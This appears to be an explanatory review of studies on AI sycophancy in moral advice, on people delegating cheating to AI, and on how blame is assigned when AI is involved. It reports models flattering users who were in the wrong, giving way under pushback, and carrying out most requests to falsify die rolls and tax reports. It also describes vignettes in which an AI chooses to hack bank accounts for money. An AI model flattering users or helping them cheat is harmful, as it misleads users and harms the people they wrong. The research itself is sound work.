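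Most replies took no stance, according to counts in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The average model explicitly approved in about 25% of all its replies and disapproved in 3%, while people approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The gap between models and people therefore comes at least as much from models disapproving less often as from their approving more often.

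The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Models had to give only a verdict, and on average they cleared the poster 51% of the time. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The human rate was 0% only because of how the researchers chose the posts, and a model that tossed a coin would clear the poster half the time without favouring anybody.

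*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a test that largely avoids this problem. It uses 1,591 pairs of posts. In each pair, one post is by someone the forum cleared, and the other retells the same quarrel from the opponent's side. A model that clears the narrator in both versions is probably siding with whoever is asking, whether or not the forum's verdict was right.

The remaining 6,560 prompts were sentences about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Models approved of the act in 47% of the replies that took a stance. The researchers had no human answers to compare with these replies.

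All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations with Claude in spring 2026. When it tested Claude Opus 4.7 and the previous version on difficult conversations, it found about half as much sycophancy in Opus 4.7. These rates aren't comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, because Anthropic counted behavior such as excessive praise and giving way under pressure, and used one of its own models as the judge.

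### One quarrel, two verdicts

In one of the forum posts, a man says he quietly told his parents at Christmas, in his brother's house, that his wife was six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife had had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. His siblings became suspicious when his wife was sick and wasn't drinking, so he told them too and asked them to keep it quiet. His brother told his own wife, who cried for the rest of Christmas.

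The forum's top commenter said that the author was in the wrong, but GPT-4o replied that he wasn't. It called sharing such news natural, said that he had "handled the situation as cautiously as possible" and told him not to feel guilty. For their experiments, the researchers also had GPT-4o write a disapproving reply using the commenter's arguments. It said that the news could have waited, that the author had shared it in his sister-in-law's own home, and that the decision was partly his wife's to make.

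The disapproving reply is more convincing on the main point. GPT-4o claimed that he had been as cautious as possible, but he could obviously have waited until after Christmas to tell his parents. However, the disapproving reply leaves out the brother, who passed the news on after being asked not to. It also suggests that such insensitivity may be why the sister-in-law isn't close to the author's family, when the post says that she isn't close to her own family. A good adviser might have told him that he meant well, chose a bad moment and should apologize, but neither group of participants read anything like that.

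### Three experiments

The pregnancy story was one of four that Cheng and colleagues used in their first two experiments. Participants imagined they were the story's author, read an approving or disapproving reply, and wrote a message to the other person in the story. They then rated on a seven-point scale how right their behaviour had been. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these last three ratings to measure willingness to make amends.

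In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel from their past in an eight-turn conversation with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers admitted only people who had been in a situation very similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

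The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. The percentages are relative to the disapproval group.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Stories, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
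| Live conversation about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a one-paragraph story. Even so, a shift of one point out of seven is large for one conversation. Neither a warm tone nor the label changed how much the replies affected people's judgments, although participants rated replies labelled as human as better and more trustworthy. The label also made little difference in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues.

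The paper also says that flattery makes people less willing to take responsibility. This claim rests on the ratings of amends and on the messages participants wrote to the other person in the story. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

### Approval compared with what?

These differences are between participants who were approved of and participants who were condemned. The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply and no group that talked to nobody, and the researchers didn't ask participants beforehand how right they felt. The one-point gap in the live experiment could therefore come from flattery, criticism or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

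The approving version was realistic. When the researchers gave ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations, they endorsed users' actions about as often as the approving version did. Unlike ordinary chatbots, the condemning version had to find fault with the user no matter what the user described.

The stories support the paper's claim that sycophancy distorts judgment better than the live experiment does. In the stories, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that the people who felt more in the right were mistaken. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels. The chatbot probably condemned some participants who had done nothing wrong, and its criticism distorted their judgment.

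In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a single-session experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. In a separate three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, but they were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them.

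These results suggest that much of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the criticism. They aren't conclusive, because blaming someone else less is not the same as feeling less in the right, and users may have found the neutral chatbot reassuring too. But the evidence that an approving chatbot makes people less willing to apologise than they would be without any chatbot is much weaker than the evidence that it makes them less willing than a critical chatbot would.

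### Trust and preference

Participants in the *Science* experiments rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more willing to use the same AI again, and trusted its competence and integrity 6 to 9% more. But each participant saw only one version, so nobody chose between them, and some may simply have disliked being condemned.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which, and then choose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

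More flattery doesn't always please people more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants liked a chatbot that had been made more sycophantic no better than the ordinary version, and if anything liked it less. The paper's explanation is that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level of sycophancy users prefer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests that the kind of flattery also matters. People tend to like an AI that sounds excited about what they say, but not one that grovels.

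People may also fail to recognise flattery. In the live experiment, 7% of those who had talked to the approving chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving one. In the second experiment, an approving reply raised participants' sense of being in the right more when they thought their adviser was more objective. If users' ratings guide training, their preference for approval could also shape the models.

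### Strangers or friends as the standard

In a July 2026 letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argues that the highly rated comments and expert advice used for comparison may not reflect how people respond to each other in ordinary life, where they flatter too. A friend who heard the pregnancy story would probably say that its author meant well, so the models might not be unusually kind compared with friends.

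Cheng and colleagues replied, also under the heading *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. The same person may use it as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. The researchers chose people with no stake in the quarrel for their comparison because many users regard AI as neutral, and they got similar results with the judgments of online crowdworkers. They leave open whether friends would agree with the models more often.

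The reply is persuasive about how the models compare with strangers. People also know their friends are partial and can allow for it, which is harder with an adviser they believe to be objective. But agreement among strangers doesn't show they are right. Strangers also hear only one side, and some are harsh. One human answer in the comparison called the person asking selfish and deluded.

In another of the four stories, the judgment depends on who is asked. A 15-year-old who lives with her father and aunt told her mother, at a birthday dinner, that her aunt was "the one who actually raised me". Her mother wanted an apology, but her father and aunt said she didn't owe one. The forum's top commenter, who doesn't know the family as the father and aunt do, said the girl was in the wrong.

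### From one session to months of use

People may agree that they should apologise and still not do it. The messages are the closest the *Science* experiments come to measuring conduct, but the researchers asked participants to write them to fictional people and explain why they were in the right or in the wrong. In the live experiment, the quarrel was in the past, so some participants may have reconciled long before. The researchers didn't check whether anyone later contacted the other person. Anthropic has records of real conversations, but it can't tell what users did afterwards either.

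Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial that gives some idea of the effects of repeated use. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because approval might do harm. The researchers measured attitudes and self-reported behaviour, but not moral judgments of particular acts or willingness to make amends.

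Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on users' intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or on how favourably they compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06). If flattery made people steadily more self-righteous, these measures might have shown some sign of it, though three weeks is a short time and the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

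How people felt about others did change. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), but didn't report spending less time with other people. In a separate single-session experiment with 592 people, those who had used a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked their problem through enough (d = 0.26). People who act on that feeling may not talk to a friend who would have told them to apologise, but no one has yet shown that this happens.

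### People who blame themselves too readily

Cheng and colleagues treat a greater willingness to apologise as an improvement, but it is one only if the person has something to apologise for. Someone who apologises whenever a partner shouts at them would score high on willingness to make amends, especially if they also agreed that they should change something about themselves. The preprint cites research on shame for this measure. If a chatbot told this person they had done nothing wrong, it could be correcting a mistake.

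Some evidence suggests that people differ in this way. In the first experiment, participants who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress, rated themselves as less in the right and were more willing to make amends, whichever reply they had read. Meng's letter also raises the needs of vulnerable people. In the passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis Says, 2026), Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could also reduce perceived empathy, and calls the balance between support and disagreement an open problem. None of these studies specifically tested whether approval helps people who blame themselves excessively. The three-week trial found no benefit to emotional well-being from the sycophantic chatbot, but its participants were a cross-section of Americans.

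Even for such people, a model's approval is weak evidence that they did nothing wrong if it would probably have approved anyway. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the wrong, and a model clears 90% of users who did nothing wrong and 51% of those who were in the wrong. Its approval should raise her confidence that she did nothing wrong from 50% to only 64%. If the model cleared 79% of users who were in the wrong, as Qwen does, her confidence should rise to only 53%. At Gemini's rate of 18%, it should rise to 83%.

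A flattering model might not even reassure her for long, because if she keeps insisting that the quarrel was her fault, it could end up agreeing. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar weakness with factual questions. After a chatbot with a strongly sycophantic persona was asked whether it was sure, its final answer was right only 8.7% of the time, compared with 81.9% for one with an objective persona.

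## Do people accept worse conduct when an AI carries it out for them?

People now let AI systems fill in tax forms, set prices and write reviews for them, and they could gain by lying in each of these tasks. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating. The experiments mainly measured what people did or told someone else to do, not what they thought was wrong.

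### Telling a machine to cheat

Most of the evidence comes from a version of the die-roll task. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The researchers knew every roll, so they could tell exactly who had lied, but people tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll in private.

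| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who chose full honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | State what to report for each of the six possible results | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |
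| A chatbot or another person | Write instructions in ordinary language | about 75% |

The first four rows come from a study that randomly assigned 597 Americans to one of the four methods. In a second study of 801 people, delegation was optional. About half chose to delegate, and they were about as honest as the people who had no choice. The last row comes from a separate study of 390 people.

The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers scored the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a random setting would have had a 14% chance of being scored that way, compared with 33% for a random choice among the sets of examples. But the participants were not choosing at random. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can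 increase dishonest behavior*. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the average reported rolls.

The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules. A rule that turns every 1 into a 6 is an explicit instruction to lie, so vagueness can't explain the drop. One possible reason is that people who reported for themselves had to lie separately about each roll, just after seeing it, whereas people who wrote rules could settle all ten reports at once. A group that had to plan its own reports in advance would have shown how much of the drop was due to the machine.

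### Requests and compliance

The experiments found that people ask for more cheating when they don't have to say so explicitly. They also found that machines carry out openly dishonest requests more often than people do, but that finding isn't about the morals of the person delegating.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask a chatbot for detectably more cheating than they asked of a human. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, perhaps because some people only hinted at it. One participant, quoted in Scientific American, asked the agent to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

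Köbis and colleagues found a small difference between delegating to a chatbot and delegating to a human in a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. In another experiment, people chose an agent by looking at its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Overall, people cheat much more when they delegate than when they act for themselves, but they seem to ask for nearly as much cheating from a human as from an AI. The largest effects came when people instructed the AI with the dial or training examples, which nobody uses to instruct a human.

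The researchers recruited another 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and offered them a bonus for following them. These people complied with 42% of the requests for full cheating, compared with 93% for GPT-4, 98% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 79% for Llama 3.3. In the tax game, people complied with 26% and GPT-4 with 61%. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions forbidding the agent to misreport rolls, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add it.

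An AI's compliance could still affect the user's morals indirectly. Someone who asks a colleague to falsify an expense claim may be refused and learn that other people think it is wrong, but a compliant AI would produce the claim without that feedback. Over many requests, the lack of refusals might change what the person regards as normal, but these experiments were too short to show this.

### Vague instructions

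Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them profit while the machine works out the details of the lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

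If people cheat because they can avoid knowing exactly what the machine will do, showing them should reduce cheating. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, with 788 people and the same kind of dial. Half could preview what the machine would report at each setting. They asked for just as much cheating as the others, even though they previewed seven or eight settings on average and predicted their earnings more accurately.

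The researchers also varied the labels on the dial. When the ends were labeled "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 11% of participants chose full honesty and 31% chose the most dishonest setting. When the labels were "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the figures were 30% and 20%. People therefore seem to find it easier to cheat more because the label doesn't call it cheating than because they don't know what the machine will do.

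Part of this result may have a more innocent explanation. Participants who find "maximize profit" on a dial that the researchers built may reasonably conclude that the researchers allow it. They can't reasonably conclude that from a dial marked "cheating", though that label also hints at which answer the researchers would approve of. Even with that label, 70% of people asked for at least some false reports, far more than the 5% who lied when reporting for themselves in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, although the samples were different. Neither the hidden details nor the polite label can explain most of that gap.

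### Felt responsibility and convenient beliefs

People may also cheat more through a machine because they feel less responsible for what it does. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) tested this with a dictator game, in which participants divided $10 with another person who had no say. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment much longer. About 35% did so anyway, and they gave the recipient significantly less. In a control condition, a simple computer program that did not seem to act as an agent replaced ChatGPT in an otherwise identical procedure. This separated the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from the effect of putting any software between the two people.

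People with a generally prosocial outlook, who would be expected to give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which suggests that those who chose to involve it weren't just meaner to begin with. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that prosocial people have the most to gain from involving it, since acting selfishly troubles them more. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it. But because participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, some generous people may have already decided to keep more than usual and then looked for an excuse. Randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT would show whether it makes them less generous.

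In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied a choice in which delegating earned people nothing. In two experiments, 5,639 participants were offered a choice between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. They could also delegate the choice and never learn the outcome. In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated when the choice would go to an AI and 7% when it would go to another participant. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%.

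These results suggest that some people want to escape a hard choice and find it easier to hand over to an AI. They don't show that people accept worse conduct from an AI, because neither donation is wrong. On a five-point scale, people who delegated rated their own responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower than people who decided for themselves. The gap was about a quarter of a point wider when the delegate was an AI. However, people who wanted less responsibility may have been more likely to delegate.

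People gave different reasons for delegating to an AI than for delegating to a person. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would make a better decision, and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it had no special insight into which children to help.

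Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into trusting the AI because they want to delegate. To test this, they told some participants in the second experiment that the choice was hypothetical and others that the researchers would carry out about one decision in ten. Among people who could delegate to an AI, those whose choice might be carried out rated AI's ability to make such choices at 2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63 among those whose choice was hypothetical (d = 0.17). Among people who could delegate only to a human, both groups rated AI's ability at 2.47.

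This pattern is consistent with a convenient belief, but the effect is small, and participants on average still doubted the AI's ability. People in the real condition had also just learned that researchers were willing to let an AI direct actual donations, which gave them some reason to think well of it. A better test would give everyone the same real AI but vary how much they stood to gain by trusting it.

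### Has the standard changed?

All three mechanisms could make people behave worse without changing what they think is right. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe a simple economic model that makes the difference precise. When someone gives less than a social norm requires, their satisfaction is

u = x − γ(c − c*)²

Here x is the money a person keeps, c is the amount they give, c* is the amount the norm requires, and γ is how much falling short bothers them. In a $10 dictator game, x = 10 − c, and the person is most satisfied when they give c* − 1/(2γ). Someone who accepts a norm of giving $5 and has a γ of 0.5 gives $4.

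Suppose this person gives only $3 when an AI makes the transfer. They may still accept the $5 norm but be half as bothered by falling short of it, so that γ is 0.25. Or falling short may bother them as much as ever, but they now think $4 is enough. The model predicts a $3 gift in both cases, so researchers who record only the gift can't tell whether the person's standard has changed or breaking it just bothers them less.

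In September 2025, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the UK how socially appropriate it was to split £10 in each of 11 ways. Participants earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one, so they had to judge what other people thought. For half of the participants, a person made the split, and for the other half, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) made it on a person's behalf. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. Participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the model made them, and the difference was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones.

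People therefore don't seem to expect less fairness from an AI that acts for someone else, though they might be more lenient about their own AI. They also don't always treat delegation harshly. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants punished bad outcomes less when the decision-maker had relied on a machine.

Other results also suggest that people keep their moral standards when they delegate to AI. If Tontrup and Sprigman are right that people involved ChatGPT to feel less guilty, those people still thought that keeping the money was wrong, or they would have had no guilt to avoid. In the dial experiment, the word "cheating" deterred some participants, who must therefore still have objected to cheating. Rahwan thinks that people have a moral compass and that delegation makes it easier to ignore.

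The best evidence on the other side comes from the same dial experiment, in which participants rated a high setting as more morally permissible when its label mentioned profit (3.89) than when it mentioned cheating (3.26). Their moral judgments changed along with their behaviour. Participants gave these ratings after choosing a setting, so some may have been excusing what they had just done. Still, people can keep believing that cheating is wrong while counting fewer things as cheating. If years of giving AI systems profitable, vaguely worded goals had that effect, people would state the same principles but judge particular acts more leniently.

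### What a test of lasting change would need

None of these studies followed people through repeated delegation over days or weeks. The ten die rolls took place in one sitting, usually under a single instruction. After trying the task themselves and delegating it to both a human and a machine, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. Hüholt and Szech call their results a snapshot and ask for longer-term studies.

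Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) found that a certain kind of bad experience with a computer negotiator could make people more willing to endorse deceptive tactics by a machine acting for them. But this change was a reaction to how the computer had treated them, not a result of getting used to delegating.

A proper test could randomly assign people to four groups for a month of tasks that reward lying. One group would give an AI vague goals, another would give it explicit rules, a third would instruct a human assistant, and the last would do the tasks themselves. Before and after the month, everyone would play an unfamiliar cheating game without help and judge some new cases of dishonesty. If delegation only makes a standard easier to break, the people who used the AI should cheat more during the month but be as honest as the others once they act alone. If their standard has fallen, they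 should cheat more in the later game and judge the new cases more leniently. If they cheat more in that game but their judgments haven't changed, that would suggest a habit, or that breaking the standard now bothers them less. Repeating the game and the judgments some weeks later would show whether any of these changes lasted.

The natural-language experiment by Köbis and colleagues could already provide a small version of this test. Every participant reported some rolls personally and wrote instructions for a human and a chatbot, in random order. Comparing the personal reports of people who delegated first with those of people who reported first would show whether a few minutes of delegating makes people less honest when they act alone.

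Any longer study would have to question the same people each time. In the theoretical model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), delegating to AI never changes anyone's moral preferences, but it changes how well people with different preferences do, and therefore how common each type becomes. For example, dishonest traders who use AI might drive honest ones out of business. A survey of different traders each year would then show standards falling, even if no trader had changed their mind.

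## Whom do people blame when an AI is involved, and does experience with AI change that?

People who cheat through an AI may feel less responsible for the result, but others may still hold them at fault. Experiments on blame in such cases show two patterns that seem to conflict. In some, people shift blame from the company behind an AI to the AI itself. In others, they assign a larger share of the blame to a person who works with an AI than to one who works with a human colleague. Much of the conflict comes from how researchers ask the question. The evidence comes from single-session experiments, mostly using invented cases. Many researchers also ask about "responsibility", a looser word than blame that can mean causing a harm or having to answer for it.

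### An AI with a name and a hobby

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the first study, 180 people read about cases based on real events, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government, and rated how much of a mind the AI seemed to have on a seven-point scale. For each extra point on that scale, they gave the AI about 4 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 less.

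That was only a correlation, so in the next study Joo varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants read about a nameless program that had put high-status people first in line for a vaccine. Others read about the same program, but it was named Tay and described as a tall man of 30 who liked hiking and had a dog. This time the 163 participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. Those who read about Tay blamed the AI about 0.7 points more than the others did, but they didn't blame the company, the programmers or the government any less, and if anything blamed them slightly more.

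In the last study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and again divided 100% of the responsibility. When the AI was described as "Tony", who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions, participants assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the company. Both differences were small, and they were statistically significant only because Joo used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Participants still held the company more responsible than Tony. Joo urges caution about the shift away from the company because it depended on how the question was asked.

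### An employee paired with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processes loans with either a colleague or an AI system. The team makes a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story doesn't say which of the two caused it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the employee and the partner.

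The employee's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. It made little difference whether the mistake was serious or a minor filing error. The effect also appeared when participants imagined being the employee. In the last experiment, they assigned themselves 56 points of responsibility when paired with an AI and 45 when paired with a colleague. When the employee was someone called Jo, the figures were 64 and 55.

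In the first experiment, participants paired with an AI put 52 points of blame on the AI and 48 on themselves. They blamed a human partner more, at 59 points. Nyilasy and colleagues find it striking that people would take on blame they could easily have put on a machine, but participants still blamed the AI slightly more than themselves.

Nyilasy and colleagues propose that perceived autonomy, or how free each partner seemed to be to act independently, explains the effect. Participants thought the employee had much more autonomy than the AI, and in a mediation analysis this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's share rose in that experiment. How much mind participants saw in the partner did not account for the effect. However, this comparison favours autonomy, because participants rated autonomy on the same kind of slider they had just used for responsibility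 but rated the partner's mind on an ordinary scale. The disagreement with Joo is also smaller than it looks, because Joo counted the ability to make intentional decisions as part of having a mind, which is close to what Nyilasy and colleagues call autonomy.

### Dividing blame and rating it

In Joo's research, the company lost blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total, and Nyilasy and colleagues always had their participants divide one. To see why this matters, suppose a hiring program has rejected every applicant over 50, and people rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. They give the company 60 and the program 20. Other people read the same story, except that the program has a name and makes its own decisions. They give the program 44 and the company 66, perhaps because they think it was reckless to let such a program choose staff. If both groups had instead divided 100 points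 in the same proportions, the company would have received 75 from the first group and only 60 from the second, even though the second group rated it as more to blame.

Now suppose the same people must divide 100 points between the two parties in proportion to their ratings. In the first version, the company gets 60 / (60 + 20), or 75 points. In the second, it gets 66 / (66 + 44), or 60 points. The table adds an employee whose partner is either a colleague or an AI.

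| Case | Rating of the company or employee | Rating of the other party | Company's or employee's share of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a nameless program | 60 | 20 | 75 |
| Company with a humanlike program | 66 | 44 | 60 |
| Employee with a colleague | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Employee with an AI | 50 | 30 | 62.5 |

Researchers would conclude that a humanlike program makes people blame the company more if they used separate ratings, but less if they made people divide the points. The employee's share rises by 12.5 points even though nobody blames the employee more than before. Nyilasy and colleagues found an effect of about this size, so we can't tell from their results whether people blame the employee more or just blame an AI less than a colleague.

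Rating each party separately is usually a better measure of moral blame than dividing a fixed total between them. If two burglars break into a house together, each can be fully to blame, and catching the second doesn't reduce the first one's guilt. But a court that splits damages between parties does have to divide responsibility.

### Who decided to break the law

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used separate ratings from 0 to 100. Its stories involve a user, an AI and money stolen from hacked bank accounts. In the misuse version, the user tells the AI to do the hacking. In the misalignment versions, the AI chooses harmful means, or even its own goal, without anyone asking it to. The researchers also swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out.

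| Story | Blame of the person | Blame of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Person tells AI to make money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides on its own to seek money and power, and hacks | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells person to make money, person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen the crime, but they still judged humans more harshly for the same conduct. A person who decided to hack received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI. A person who only asked the other party to make money received 50, compared with 26 for an AI. The gap was at least 20 points in every role compared.

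Carro and Lagnado think that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction. That explains the misuse case well, but it's less clear why participants gave a rating of 50 to someone who had only asked an AI to make money, or 49 to someone whose AI came up with the whole plan. Perhaps they think anyone who uses a powerful system ought to supervise it. If so, people who delegate to an AI face a kind of blame that they would largely escape if they asked a human to do the same thing. The experiments don't test this directly, because none of the stories has one human instructing another.

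Participants judged causality much as they judged blame. In the misuse story, they rated the person at 82 as a cause of the losses and the AI at 62, although the AI broke into the accounts. In earlier research on cases involving two humans, people had usually picked the one who carried out the act as the main cause.

Even when people rate each party separately, how much they blame one may depend on who else is involved. Carro and Lagnado took the story in which the AI chooses to hack and added a developer who had skipped the AI's safety tests. Blame of the AI changed little, but blame of the user fell, even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. In another experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. These results may partly reflect differences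 between the samples, since Carro and Lagnado recruited new participants for these stories and compared them with participants from an earlier experiment.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found a similar trade-off in cases where a human and a machine each act autonomously and both contribute to a harm. Their three studies, with 628 people, used cases from driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and the violation raised blame about as much for machines as for humans. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether it was a human or a machine.

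Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold autonomous machines to the same moral standards as humans. Carro and Lagnado's results are evidence against this as a general claim, since their participants blamed a person more than an AI even when each had chosen the crime for itself. The difference may come from the set-up, since a machine that drives its own car beside a human driver may seem more independent than one working on a user's request.

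Averages can also hide a split between people who are willing to blame a machine and people who aren't. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people on harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants blamed designers and users more when they thought a decision was unfair or harmful, but these considerations had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. Their blame for the AI depended on whether they thought a machine was a suitable thing to blame at all. Participants who thought it was suitable blamed the AI as much as they blamed the humans. An average blame rating of 30 for an AI could therefore come from a group in which half the people gave it 60 and half gave it 0.

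### When the AI can't be at fault

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a defendant in court. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors to find out whom people blame instead. Each juror read two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping call, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear any fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

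About 36% of the jurors had given the AI some fault in at least one case. Three jurors who judged the leaked manuscript had started with the same division, giving 10 points to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They dealt with the AI's 15 points in different ways:

| Juror | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all 15 points to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 |
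| Scaled everybody up in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Moved fault towards the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of fault, the first juror's verdict would entitle the victim to $90,000 and the third's to only $75,000. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. In 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's fault went to the victim or the user. This figure is based on the assumption that the company should answer for everything its AI does. If it is instead acceptable for jurors to increase everyone's share in proportion, the figure falls to 27%.

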